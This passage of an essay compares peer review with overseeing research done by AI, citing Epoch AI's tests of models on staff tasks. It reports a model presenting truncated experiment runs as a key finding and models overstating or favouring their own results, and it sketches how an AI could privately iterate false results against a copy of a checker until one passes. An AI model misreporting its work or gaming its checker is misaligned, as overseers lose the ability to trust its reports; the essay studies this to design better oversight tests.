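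She also doubts that human oversight solves the problem, because the average reviewer probably can't work out how to use a signal if its developers can't explain it. This objection is good against a flag such as "low robustness" but weaker against a counterexample, which a specialist can check without knowing how the AI found it.

As another safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that a criticism should count towards a decision only after an independent person has checked that the evidence supports it. The critic, human or AI, would not turn the criticism into a recommendation. AAAI-26 similarly left scores out of its AI reviews. Checking every criticism would take expert time that conferences lack, but a conference could check only the one or two likely to decide whether a paper is accepted.

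### From reviewing papers to overseeing AI research

As AI systems do more research, people will have to judge whether the results are right. Peer review resembles this task in that few people have the expertise, many questions have no known answer to check against, and the work is written in fluent text meant to persuade. Reviewers tend to reward length and vouch for claims they haven't checked. These habits will probably persist when people review AI research, because they don't depend on who wrote the text.

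Overseeing research done by AI should be easier than peer review in some ways. A conference reviewer gets a paper, perhaps some code, and a few weeks of spare time. A company supervising its own AI system can log every command, rerun the experiments, and pay specialists to spend a week on one result. It can also give the same task to several copies of the system, or plant errors to see whether its staff find them, without risking a human author's career.

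In other ways it is harder. Human authors who cheat can lose papers and reputations, but it is unclear what would similarly deter an AI system. Different authors also tend to make different mistakes, while one AI system could repeat the same mistake in thousands of experiments.

Rebuttals also work differently when the author is an AI system. Human authors know what they did and can correct a reviewer who misread the paper, although they have little reason to mention an error that everyone missed. An AI system could answer every objection at once and at length. Some NeurIPS reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument, so a supervisor might do better to accept only new evidence in reply, such as a rerun or a corrected proof.

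The stakes can also be much higher than in peer review. A flawed conference paper mostly wastes other researchers' time, and they can correct it later. If an AI system wrongly reports that a new model is safe, a company may release the model before anyone finds the mistake. An average detection rate is a poor guide in such cases because one missed error could matter more than many caught ones.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

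Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested AI systems on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

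*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

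AI models do much better on tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models succeed about half the time on such tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a system that does well on these tasks will do equally well on tasks whose answers can't be checked.

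Epoch's staff had an advantage that peer reviewers usually lack, because they regularly do these tasks and know what good work looks like. They could play the expert in a sandwiching experiment. But their standards are one organisation's judgment, and the test included few tasks. It also makes AI look somewhat less capable than it is, because Epoch removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

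One of the October failures shows why reviewers need access to the work itself. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the write-up might well have believed this, but anyone who opened the logs could have seen that the runs had been cut off.

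In the November test, models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness in an AI reviewer of AI research, especially if the same model did the research. A supervisor could use a different model, but correlated errors between models would limit the benefit.

### When the author may mislead the checker

GPT-6 Astra's false finding could have been an honest mistake, and nothing in Epoch's account suggests an attempt to deceive. But an AI system can mislead its supervisor without intending to. If developers reward it for results that people approve of, it may learn to overstate its results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot, and Epoch AI's newsletter sums up the result as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

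An AI system that tried to deceive would make the detection rates from peer review much less reliable. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors of some kind. If the system can privately test different versions of a false result against a copy of the checker, and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, then 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of finding one that passes, and the supervisor sees only that version. Human authors can do the same with a public AI reviewer, but an AI system could do it faster and for every result it reports.

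Most tests with planted errors don't cover this case, because the errors aren't chosen to get past the checker. FLAWS comes closest, because one LLM had already missed its errors. In a better test for AI oversight, an AI system would revise a flawed paper repeatedly until it passed the checker. Reviewers would then get that version, along with the code and logs, and the test would measure how many of them found the flaw.
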